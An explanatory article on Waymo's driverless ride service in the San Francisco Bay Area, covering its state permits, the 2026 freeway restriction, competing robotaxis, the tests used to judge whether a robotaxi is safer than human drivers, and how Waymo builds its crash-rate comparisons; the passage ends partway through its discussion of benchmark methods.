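# Waymo in the San Francisco Bay Area: when is a robotaxi better than Uber, Lyft or a taxi?

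## Waymo's service in the Bay Area and the agencies that permit it

Waymo is an American company that sells rides in robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. It began as a Google self-driving project in 2009 and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. California has allowed Waymo to charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023, and the Bay Area is now the company's biggest market by number of cars. People can also make the same trips by taxi or by ride-hailing, which means booking a human driver by app through Uber or Lyft.

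Whether a robotaxi is better than Uber, Lyft or a taxi depends on whether the passenger cares most about the risk of injury, the length of the trip, the price or getting a car at all. Waymo's published record shows far fewer injury crashes per mile on surface streets than human drivers have. Its fares and waits differ from those of Uber and Lyft. On November 17, 2026, the state barred its cars from freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

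### How a trip runs

A passenger enters a pickup point and destination in Waymo's app and accepts the fare it shows. Waymo then sends one of two electric vehicles, a Jaguar I-PACE (a small SUV) or an Ojai (a van). The Ojai became available to all San Francisco riders in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Account holders in California must be at least 18.

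Finding a Waymo can be awkward because there is no driver to phone or wave at. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the state letter that approved Waymo's latest passenger safety plan, describes several features meant to help. Riders can move the pickup or drop-off point in real time and sound the horn to find the car. Inside, they can use an on-screen prompt to tell Waymo's support staff that they need help urgently. If something cuts the trip short, a support agent can arrange a replacement Waymo. The plan must also work for passengers with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities, though there is no driver to lift a suitcase or walk a passenger to the door.

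Software drives the car from pickup to drop-off. It locates the car on a detailed map, tracks nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), predicts where they will go, and steers and brakes accordingly. Engineers grade such systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a person constantly watches the road. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system alerts them. Waymo's cars run at Level 4, where the system does all the driving within set places and conditions, with no human needed.

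Those places and conditions make up what regulators call the "operational design domain". Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists city streets, rural roads, freeways, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog. Widespread snow or ice on the road rules out driverless operation, but that matters little in San Francisco. Waymo can also shrink the domain at any time, for some or all of its cars, by time of day, weather or area. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which usually means coming to a safe stop, whereas a Level 3 car could ask the person in the driver's seat to take over.

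### Remote assistance

The software sometimes has trouble with a scene inside its operating domain, such as a truck half across a lane with someone waving traffic around it. The car can then request remote assistance from Waymo staff, who look at the scene and give information or advice while the software keeps driving.

California's rules distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, defines a remote driver as someone who performs some or all of the driving in real time from another place. It defines a remote assistant as someone who gives the car information, or a revised goal, so that it can continue a trip it could not manage alone. Assistants must hold a driver's license, which may be a foreign one, so a company can base them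 abroad. They must be able to immobilize the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police or firefighters. Since July 2026, emergency officials have also had a right to a dedicated phone line that staff must answer within 30 seconds.

Because the assistant is not steering, a slow answer should not by itself cause a collision, but it can leave the car stopped in the road with a passenger inside.

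Waymo cars request remote assistance fairly often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, based on data that Waymo must file with the state. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The per-ride figure overstates how often passengers notice a stop, since some stops happen when the car is empty. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so if empty and occupied cars need help equally often, a passenger would experience a stop about once in 48 rides.

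Comparisons of crash rates use Waymo's count of rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Despite the name, these include empty miles, which a car drives with no passenger on the way to a pickup or back to a depot. By Hubbard's figures, empty miles made up 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026.

Since November 17, Waymo rides from San Francisco to Palo Alto have had to use surface streets instead of freeways. Freeways are divided roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, with no traffic lights or crossings, and surface streets are all other roads. On the Peninsula, the strip of land south of San Francisco, US 101 and Interstate 280 are freeways, and El Camino Real, which runs between them through one town after another, is a surface street.

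### Two agencies, two permits

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates Uber, Lyft and limousine companies, decides whether the operator may carry passengers and charge them.

A company first applies to the DMV for a deployment permit and states its operating domain. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. To expand its area later, the company has to amend the application and wait for approval. The CPUC then checks that the company holds the DMV permit, carries insurance and has a passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders identify the right car, how they reach staff during a ride, and what staff do about a hostile person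 inside or outside the vehicle. Companies can also carry passengers under a CPUC pilot permit, but according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, they may not charge for those rides.

The DMV issued deployment permits to Waymo and Cruise, then its rival, in September 2021. Waymo's driverless territory has since grown in steps, and the DMV approved each one before the CPUC did. The dates below come from Huneycutt's letter.

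| Territory | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | in place by December 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| More of the Peninsula; parts of the Los Angeles area | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| Further parts of the Peninsula, and San José | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
| The wider Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 |

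The last step took the CPUC six and a half months from Waymo's request on January 28, 2026, compared with six weeks for the 2024 request and under eight weeks for the 2025 request. On May 1, CPUC staff asked for more detail on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo answered on May 15, and staff found the answers responsive.

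The only protests came from San Diego's transit agency and that agency's taxicab advisory committee. They argued that stopped Waymos could block buses and trolleys, that the service would take work from taxi drivers, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come to their areas. Another 29 organizations and individuals wrote in support, including groups for blind people, cyclists' groups, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. CPUC staff dismissed the protests without ruling on their merits. Objections to policy are not valid grounds for protest at this stage, because the commission had already settled the policy in an earlier decision, in which it declined to give cities a veto. Staff referred the protesters to the commission's open rulemaking on driverless cars.

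For the August approval, CPUC staff found that Waymo's safety plan was complete and met the commission's requirements. They left it to the DMV to judge whether the cars drive safely, and the DMV's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Neither agency had to find that a Waymo ride is safer, quicker or better value than an Uber ride.

The DMV can also withdraw or restrict a company's permission. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Officials alleged that Cruise had paused the crash video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver, and General Motors later closed the service. Under the rules of April 28, 2026,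 the DMV can instead restrict a company's fleet size, service area, hours, road types or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. The company can apply to have the limit lifted after showing that it has fixed the problem. The freeway order of November 2026 restricted Waymo by road type, so its surface-street service kept running.

### What Waymo serves in December 2026

Waymo is now permitted to operate in nearly the whole Bay Area, but passengers can get a car in a much smaller part of it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo announces big CA service expansion* (2026) lists the North Bay, the East Bay and the South Bay in the approval. On November 18, 2026, Waymo's Bay Area service covered only San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, the three districts where it suspended rides because a storm had flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area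 as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Waymo may lawfully carry paying passengers around Oakland or San Rafael, but it had not opened there by that date.

Maxwell (2026) wrote in August, in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, that Waymo would expand gradually and turn first to San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo's state filings can mislead about the pace of this expansion. Hubbard notes that the area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties, but reads the increase as a sign of intent because the public version of the data omits the number of trips in each tract.

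The best public figures for the size of Waymo's Bay Area fleet are estimates, because Waymo does not publish its fleet by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown from September 2026 that puts more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, serving more than 860 square kilometers (about 330 square miles). Los Angeles came second with more than 900 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 cars nationally in October, so about three in ten were in the Bay Area. Waymo aims to have 20,000 nationally by the end of 2027.

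Ride counts are available only for the whole state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was its busiest month there and 50% above September 2025. It had completed fewer rides in July and August, around 288,000 a week, during and just after an earlier voluntary pause in freeway driving. If cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles are equally busy, the Bay Area would account for around 200,000 of September's weekly rides. These figures predate the November freeway order.

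The permit covers all hours, and Waymo offers rides around the clock, except during closures like the one on November 18. It also serves the region's two largest airports. Waymo announced curbside service at San José Mineta International in November 2025. In January 2026 it began taking some riders to and from San Francisco International, where the cars stopped at the rental car center, a short ride from the terminals on the airport's train. Under the freeway order, rides to either airport must stay on surface streets.

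Reports disagree on how many places Waymo serves nationally, and they use different units. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives the company's own count of 13 "operating areas" in November 2026, five of which had freeway driving before the pause. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counts 15 metropolitan areas in October, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities in September. Part of the gap may come from when each report starts counting a place, because Waymo admits riders gradually in a new city, as it did in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Waymo lists the Bay Area as a single area, although the service there runs through many separate cities.

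### Other robotaxis in the Bay Area

Waymo is the only company selling driverless rides in the region. Zoox, which Amazon owns, also carries passengers in San Francisco, in driverless vehicles that have no steering wheel. In early December it added eight neighborhoods, including the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview, and lengthened its hours, according to *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026). Its rides were free as of September. Federal regulators gave it an exemption in July that allows it to charge (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*), but to do so in California it would still need a CPUC deployment permit, and an August copy of the commission's list shows it with only pilot permits. Tesla charges for rides, but a human sits at the wheel. *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator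 Confirms* (EVXL, 2026) reports that as of March the company held the same kind of charter permit as a limousine firm and its drivers supervised a Level 2 system, so a Tesla ride counts as ride-hailing in this comparison. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro announced on November 24 that they had begun tests with nobody at the wheel in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Their employees will ride first, and the public should be able to book through the Uber app in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). WeRide and Tensor, two smaller developers, also hold pilot permits, which do not allow them to charge fares.

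## Tests for calling a robotaxi better than a human-driven ride

The state's permits do not rank Waymo against Uber, Lyft or a taxi, so comparing them requires a separate test, and several are in use. Most of the safety tests compare the robotaxi with a human driver, who may be average, professional, alert or careful, depending on the test. The exception is the DMV's standard of no unreasonable risk.

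### The average driver

The most common test is whether a robotaxi has fewer crashes per million miles than the average human driver. Engineers call this a "positive risk balance". The idea owes much to a German government ethics commission, which said in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that German carmakers in particular have treated this standard as their guide to acceptable safety.

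Waymo applies the test on its public safety data page and reports a large advantage. It compares the number of its cars involved in crashes per million rider-only miles with the rate for human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities. It does this separately for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo treats a difference as statistically significant when its 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, excludes zero.

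The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, also judges robotaxis this way. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins says the standard should be "progress, not perfection", and that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles rather than one viral video.

The main objection is that the human average is a low standard. It includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi that only matches it drives worse than most sober people. It also includes old cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, while its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Road type matters as well. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times higher on the most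 dangerous kind of road than on the safest.

Defenders can reply that a robotaxi replaces real drivers in real cars. That is a good argument for a city that wants fewer injuries overall, but a weaker one for a passenger who could ride with a sober driver in a new car.

### Ride-hailing and taxi drivers

For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and Uber, Lyft or a taxi, a more relevant test is whether robotaxis have fewer crashes of a given severity per million miles than Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers have on comparable trips. Neither California agency that regulates robotaxis applies this test. The most similar requirement was proposed by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he proposes that robotaxis should avoid crashes as well as "a competent human commercial vehicle driver".

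A passenger's own risk depends on the miles of the ride, but pedestrians are also exposed to the car's empty miles. Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty, so its fleet drives about 1.9 miles for each mile with a passenger. If two services have the same crash rate per mile, the one that drives more empty miles for the same ride puts pedestrians at greater risk.

Another objection is that many robotaxi riders would not otherwise have taken an Uber. Some would have taken a bus, which is safer per passenger mile, and some would have stayed at home. Koopman would therefore count deaths per head of population as well as per mile. A commenter on the essay replied that extra trips benefit the people who make them, and that society already accepts some road risk in exchange for mobility. The objection matters to a city planning its transport, but it has little bearing on someone who has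 already decided to take a car and is choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver.

### The alert driver

Waymo also compares its software with a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the comparison works.

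The test covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver who runs a red light into the Waymo's path. Waymo collects such scenes from human crashes and near-crashes, its own driving and its engineers' knowledge of the area. It simulates each scene with recorded or simulated sensor data, first with the candidate software driving and then with the model driver, which reacts after a delay fitted to data on human response times. Waymo simulates the model driver braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. It then compares the two drivers on collisions and on the risk of serious injury.

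To pass, the software must do about as well as the model or better in each group of related scenes. Waymo groups the scenes by type of conflict and by who else is involved, so good results against cars cannot offset poor results against cyclists. Waymo does not require a win in every scene, partly because the model has an unfair advantage over a real person, who has to choose which way to swerve without knowing how each choice would end.

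This benchmark is demanding because the modeled driver always watches the road, while every real driver sometimes looks away. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, putting the modeled driver in place of the driver who had to respond cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo (2022) reported using the test before it removed drivers from its cars in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco, and for every new software release since.

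The test excludes sensor failures, and its result is not a crash rate because Waymo does not weight the scenes by how often they occur. Koopman's main complaint is that the model driver reacts only once a conflict is visible. The model also starts from the speed and position Waymo's software had already chosen. If the software approaches a crowded crosswalk too fast, so does the model driver, and the software can perform as well as the model even though a careful person would have slowed down a block earlier.

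Waymo has partly answered this. In June 2026 it introduced a successor, the Reference Driver, developed with researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands (Waymo, 2026). The new model simulates a driver who forms beliefs about what other people will do, revises them as the scene develops and chooses actions that keep surprises small. It can slow down before a conflict begins. Researchers can use its code under a non-commercial license to check whether the model behaves like a careful person. However, Waymo still chooses the test scenes and scores its own software.

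### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that driverless cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without. To be authorized, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally.

This test is broader than the alert-driver test. NIEON measures how well a car escapes an emergency, while a careful and competent driver also obeys road signs, slows down in rain and gives cyclists room. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cover all of this, along with roadworks, emergency crews and staying within the limits of the car's design. They also rule out any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the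 government plans to put the final text to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Like Britain's standard, the rules require safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver.

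Critics say the phrase "careful and competent driver" is vague, and some say it sets too low a standard for a machine. When an earlier British government proposed it, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Department for Transport concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition. It replies that people can readily describe careful driving as a set of behaviors, and that examiners can test those behaviors before a car carries anyone. The Dutch vehicle authority went further in one assessment, equating a careful and competent driver with someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

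The department also considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to prove such a figure, collision records vary between police forces, and the result would be known only after the cars were on the road. The first reason is weaker in the Bay Area, where Waymo had driven 82 million rider-only miles by June 2026.

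### No unreasonable risk

The California DMV's standard involves no comparison with a human driver. Under its April 2026 rules, a company must use a structured safety case to show that it meets the standard, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy cars commercially.

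A safety case is a documented argument, made up of claims, reasoning and evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. One claim might be that the software handles red-light runners as well as an alert driver would. The evidence would be results from simulated tests, and the reasoning would explain why the simulated scenes represent the streets in question. Other claims would cover brakes, sensors, software updates and remote assistance staff. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's version, which sorts dangerous driving behavior by how badly it could hurt someone and by whether the Waymo or another road user started the conflict.

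A safety case can therefore contain the other tests. But it is a weak test of "better" because a company can satisfy it without outperforming anyone. Koopman points out that regulators enforce this standard mostly through recalls, which need a specific defect, so a car that crashes more than its rivals for no identifiable reason passes. He imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous than today's, even though no car had a faulty part.

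Koopman accepts the standard as a minimum but wants other conditions added. Another concern is that the company seeking the permit writes the case. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that participants in six British government workshops on driverless cars put the most trust in independent certification and real-world results, and distrusted information that came straight from manufacturers.

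### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want more than any of these tests requires. The British firm DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in December 2024 whether they would use a driverless car at various levels of safety. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports the answers:

| Safety compared with a competent and careful human driver | Share willing to use it |
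|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

So a car that exactly met the British legal standard would attract little more than a third of the respondents. Earlier research by Liu and colleagues set a higher bar. As Koopman and Widen summarize it, people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one about a hundred times as safe.

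These figures record what people say about cars that most of them have never used, and respondents interpret words like "slightly" and "much" differently. Many also underestimate the risk on today's roads. In the DG Cities survey, 92% guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who thinks human drivers are safer than they are will ask for less improvement in total than "much safer" implies.

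People also judge individual crashes harshly. Participants in the British workshops often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the accidents they were shown. Koopman expects the same from newspaper readers, most of whom think they drive better than average.

### RAND's argument for early deployment

If regulators waited for a car that satisfied everyone, people would die in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to count how many. Their report *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares a policy that admits driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives the reasoning, which runs as follows:

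1. Human drivers kill a great many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016.
2. A driverless car that is even slightly safer than the average driver saves lives on the miles it takes over.
3. The software improves with experience of varied roads and weather.
4. Small test fleets gather that experience slowly, and widespread use gathers it quickly.
5. Buyers take decades to switch to a new kind of car, so a later start delays most of the benefit.

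Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing an early start for self-driving cars with a later one. The early start saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most, even though the first cars were less safe. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of driving faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

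The conclusion depends most on the third and fourth premises. In the model, safety improves with use, but a bad software update can make every car in a fleet less safe overnight. Regulators also have options between allowing nationwide sales and keeping the cars off the road. Waymo has operated in a few cities under permits that expand in steps, which gives the software experience while limiting the harm if something goes wrong.

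Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, a risk not included in the death counts. She therefore put the right threshold "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was then president of Nuro, now Uber's partner in driverless tests, and said that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

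Some critics reject the reasoning itself. *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the argument that a drug company whose trial kills patients cannot excuse itself by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway, though Schneier finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The comparison fits best if the new cars are more dangerous than human drivers at first, which RAND's policy does not allow. Even so, pedestrians crossing in front of a robotaxi, unlike trial patients, have not consented to the risk.

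### Why a good average may not be enough

Koopman agrees that a robotaxi should have no more crashes than human drivers, but he doesn't think that test is sufficient. In his hypothetical, every car in America becomes driverless and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Almost nobody would accept that result, despite the large fall in deaths.

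Koopman's "risk hot spots" include harm concentrated on one group, such as pedestrians or road workers, and failures that a careful driver would avoid, such as driving into floodwater or a closed construction zone. His *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* uses the example of the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Several of the car's mistakes, such as braking late, were ones a human might also have made, but driving off with a person trapped underneath was not. Koopman expects the public to judge the car by that mistake.

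Supporters of the average-driver test reply, with good reason, that if a fleet cuts total deaths, taking it off the road because of its unusual failures means accepting more deaths from ordinary crashes. The victims of those crashes matter just as much, although they get less news coverage.

The objection is about prediction as well as fairness, so even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a reason to look beyond the average. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software and shares its faults. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update or a large power cut could cause many serious crashes at once. A good average over past miles is little help in predicting such an event if it has not happened yet, and the only warning can be an odd failure that hurt nobody.

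The two sides differ little in practice when a company can fix a fault quickly or keep its cars away from the places where it occurs, because regulators can demand either step without giving up the lives saved elsewhere. They differ most over faults that nobody knows how to fix, in a fleet that is still safer overall.

### Adding price, time and availability

A safer ride can still be a worse service. Passengers also care about the fare, the wait, how long the trip takes and whether a car will come at all. Some want a driver who can help with a wheelchair or a suitcase, while others prefer having no stranger in the car. When a comparison covers several of these factors, the answer depends on how one weighs them.

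Under the strictest rule, a service is better only if it is at least as good on every criterion and ahead on at least one. This rule requires no judgment about which criteria matter most, but it often gives no answer. A weighted total always gives an answer, because it converts every criterion into a common unit, such as dollars, and adds them up. A third rule sets minimum conditions, excludes any service that fails one, however good it is otherwise, and uses the weighted total to choose among the rest. Koopman favors minimum conditions for safety, borrowing the idea of "satisficing", or settling for good enough, from the economist Herbert Simon.

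The three rules can disagree about the same pair of services. Here is an invented 5-mile trip:

| | Robotaxi | Ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | $21 | $24 |
| Wait plus ride | 30 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 1 | 4 |
| Entries into closed construction zones per million miles | 2 | 0.1 |

Under the strictest test, a service is better only if it is at least as good on every measure, and neither service passes. The robotaxi is cheaper and has fewer injury crashes, but it is slower and mistakenly drives into more construction zones.

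For a weighted total, suppose the passenger values time at $30 an hour and puts the cost of an injury crash at $200,000 and of an entry into a construction zone at $20,000. The robotaxi trip then costs $21 in fare, $15 in time, $1 in crash risk and 20 cents in construction-zone risk, or $37.20. The ride-hailing trip costs $24, $13, $4 and 1 cent for the same items, or $41.01, which is $3.81 more. If the passenger values time at more than about $87 an hour, the ride-hailing trip is better because it is four minutes faster.

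The test could also set two minimum conditions, no more than 4 injury crashes per million miles and no more than 0.5 entries into closed construction zones. The ride-hailing service meets both, but the robotaxi fails the second, so ride-hailing wins even though it has four times as many injury crashes. If a software update cut the robotaxi's entries to 0.3, it would meet both conditions and win on the total.

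The example shows how easily a total can hide a rare failure. Construction-zone entries would change the result only if each were valued at more than $420,000, over twice the figure for an injury crash. Minimum conditions can also have a drawback, because the rule here sends the passenger to the service with more injuries. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the construction-zone entries are a sign of more serious failures to come.

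A passenger can reasonably trade a few minutes against a few dollars, but workers in a construction zone bear risk from the ride without getting a cheaper fare. That is a reason for regulators to set minimum conditions on the workers' behalf. California's system roughly works this way, with the DMV setting limits and passengers choosing among the services that remain.

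## How Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers

According to Waymo, its cars in the San Francisco area had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against 6.71 for human drivers in general on surface streets in the same places. The invented trip assumed rates of 1 for the robotaxi and 4 for ride-hailing. Waymo can count its own crashes almost directly, but it estimates the human rate from police records, traffic counts and two adjustments, both of which raise the San Francisco figure. Most of the possible error is therefore in the human rate.

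### Waymo's crashes and miles

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that US federal regulators have required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. It must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury or any airbag goes off. Outsiders can repeat the count because the government publishes these reports and Waymo lists the report number of each crash it includes.

Waymo then sorts the crashes into three severity groups. One covers crashes in which anyone was injured, whether in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot. Another covers crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The serious-injury group covers crashes in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo requests the police report for each serious crash because the human figures also depend on police records. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown,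 so a recent serious crash can be temporarily missing from the count.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and crashes in which the car was parked in a legal space, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. The rule is the same for Waymo and human drivers, but a crash in which a robotaxi swerved and made two other cars collide would not be counted.

Waymo's headline results exclude minor crashes. In San Francisco, 43% of Waymo's reported crashes, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such crashes, so nobody can estimate a comparable rate with confidence. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing property-damage crashes after regulators changed the reporting rules in June 2025. Operators no longer have to report a crash that injures nobody and does little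 damage if another vehicle hit theirs, and no data on human drivers excludes the same crashes.

Waymo has also broadened its definition of an injury. In October 2024, it began to include crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, partly in response to Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, two outsiders who had worked through the data. It also added a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the riderless bike tumbled into a Waymo's lane. Only a handful of crashes changed category, and all of the changes made Waymo's record look worse.

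Waymo divides each crash count by its rider-only miles. Through June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million of these miles, with 82.4 million in the Bay Area, 92.1 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo discloses this mileage voluntarily, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

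### Human crashes from police records

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from state databases of police-reported crashes. It counts the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then divides by government estimates of the miles passenger vehicles drove on those streets. John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers published the first version of these county rates in 2024.

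A national crash rate would be a misleading benchmark because rates differ so much between cities. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the fatal crash rate per mile on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. Across the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways, so a benchmark that included freeway miles would make human drivers look safer than they are on city streets.

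The human crash data can be older than some of the Waymo driving it is compared with. Waymo's September 2025 files compare its crashes from September 2020 through June 2025 with a human benchmark for 2022, so the comparison would not reflect any change in how people drove after 2022.

The federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury-crash rate in police records by about 1.47 (100/68). It makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes, for which nobody has a comparable estimate, or for serious-injury crashes. Some crashes of both kinds probably go unreported too, in which case the human rates for them are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks.

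The 32% figure is uncertain. It is based on a combination of police records, insurance data and a national phone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that there is no simple way to put a confidence interval on it. Waymo also acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place, so the share in San Francisco could be higher or lower.

### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

Road safety summaries often count crashes, but the right comparison for a robotaxi company is the number of vehicles in crashes. Waymo explains why with an example of two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then hit each other.

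Suppose two drivers each drive 100 miles and then crash into each other. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But each driver crashed once in 100 miles, so an individual driver's rate is 1 per 100 miles. Counting two crashed vehicles over the 200 miles, instead of one crash, gives that individual rate.

If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a human-driven car, the company records one crash in 100 miles, because its total does not include the other car's miles. Compared with a human rate of 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, the robotaxi looks twice as dangerous as a human driver, even though it crashed just as often.

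The error would be nearly as large with real data. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the 1.9 figure would understate the human rate by more than 40%.

Counting injured people would cause other problems. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. The rate would also fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before. When two Waymos hit each other, the same number of injured people is divided by more Waymo miles.

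### Matching the streets where Waymo drives

Crash rates differ within a city too, and Waymo's cars spend more of their time in busy districts because the passengers are there. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out a correction. They divided each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometers (half a square mile) and calculated a human crash rate for each cell. They then averaged the cells, giving each one a weight equal to Waymo's miles there instead of human drivers' miles:

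human benchmark = sum over all cells of (Waymo miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

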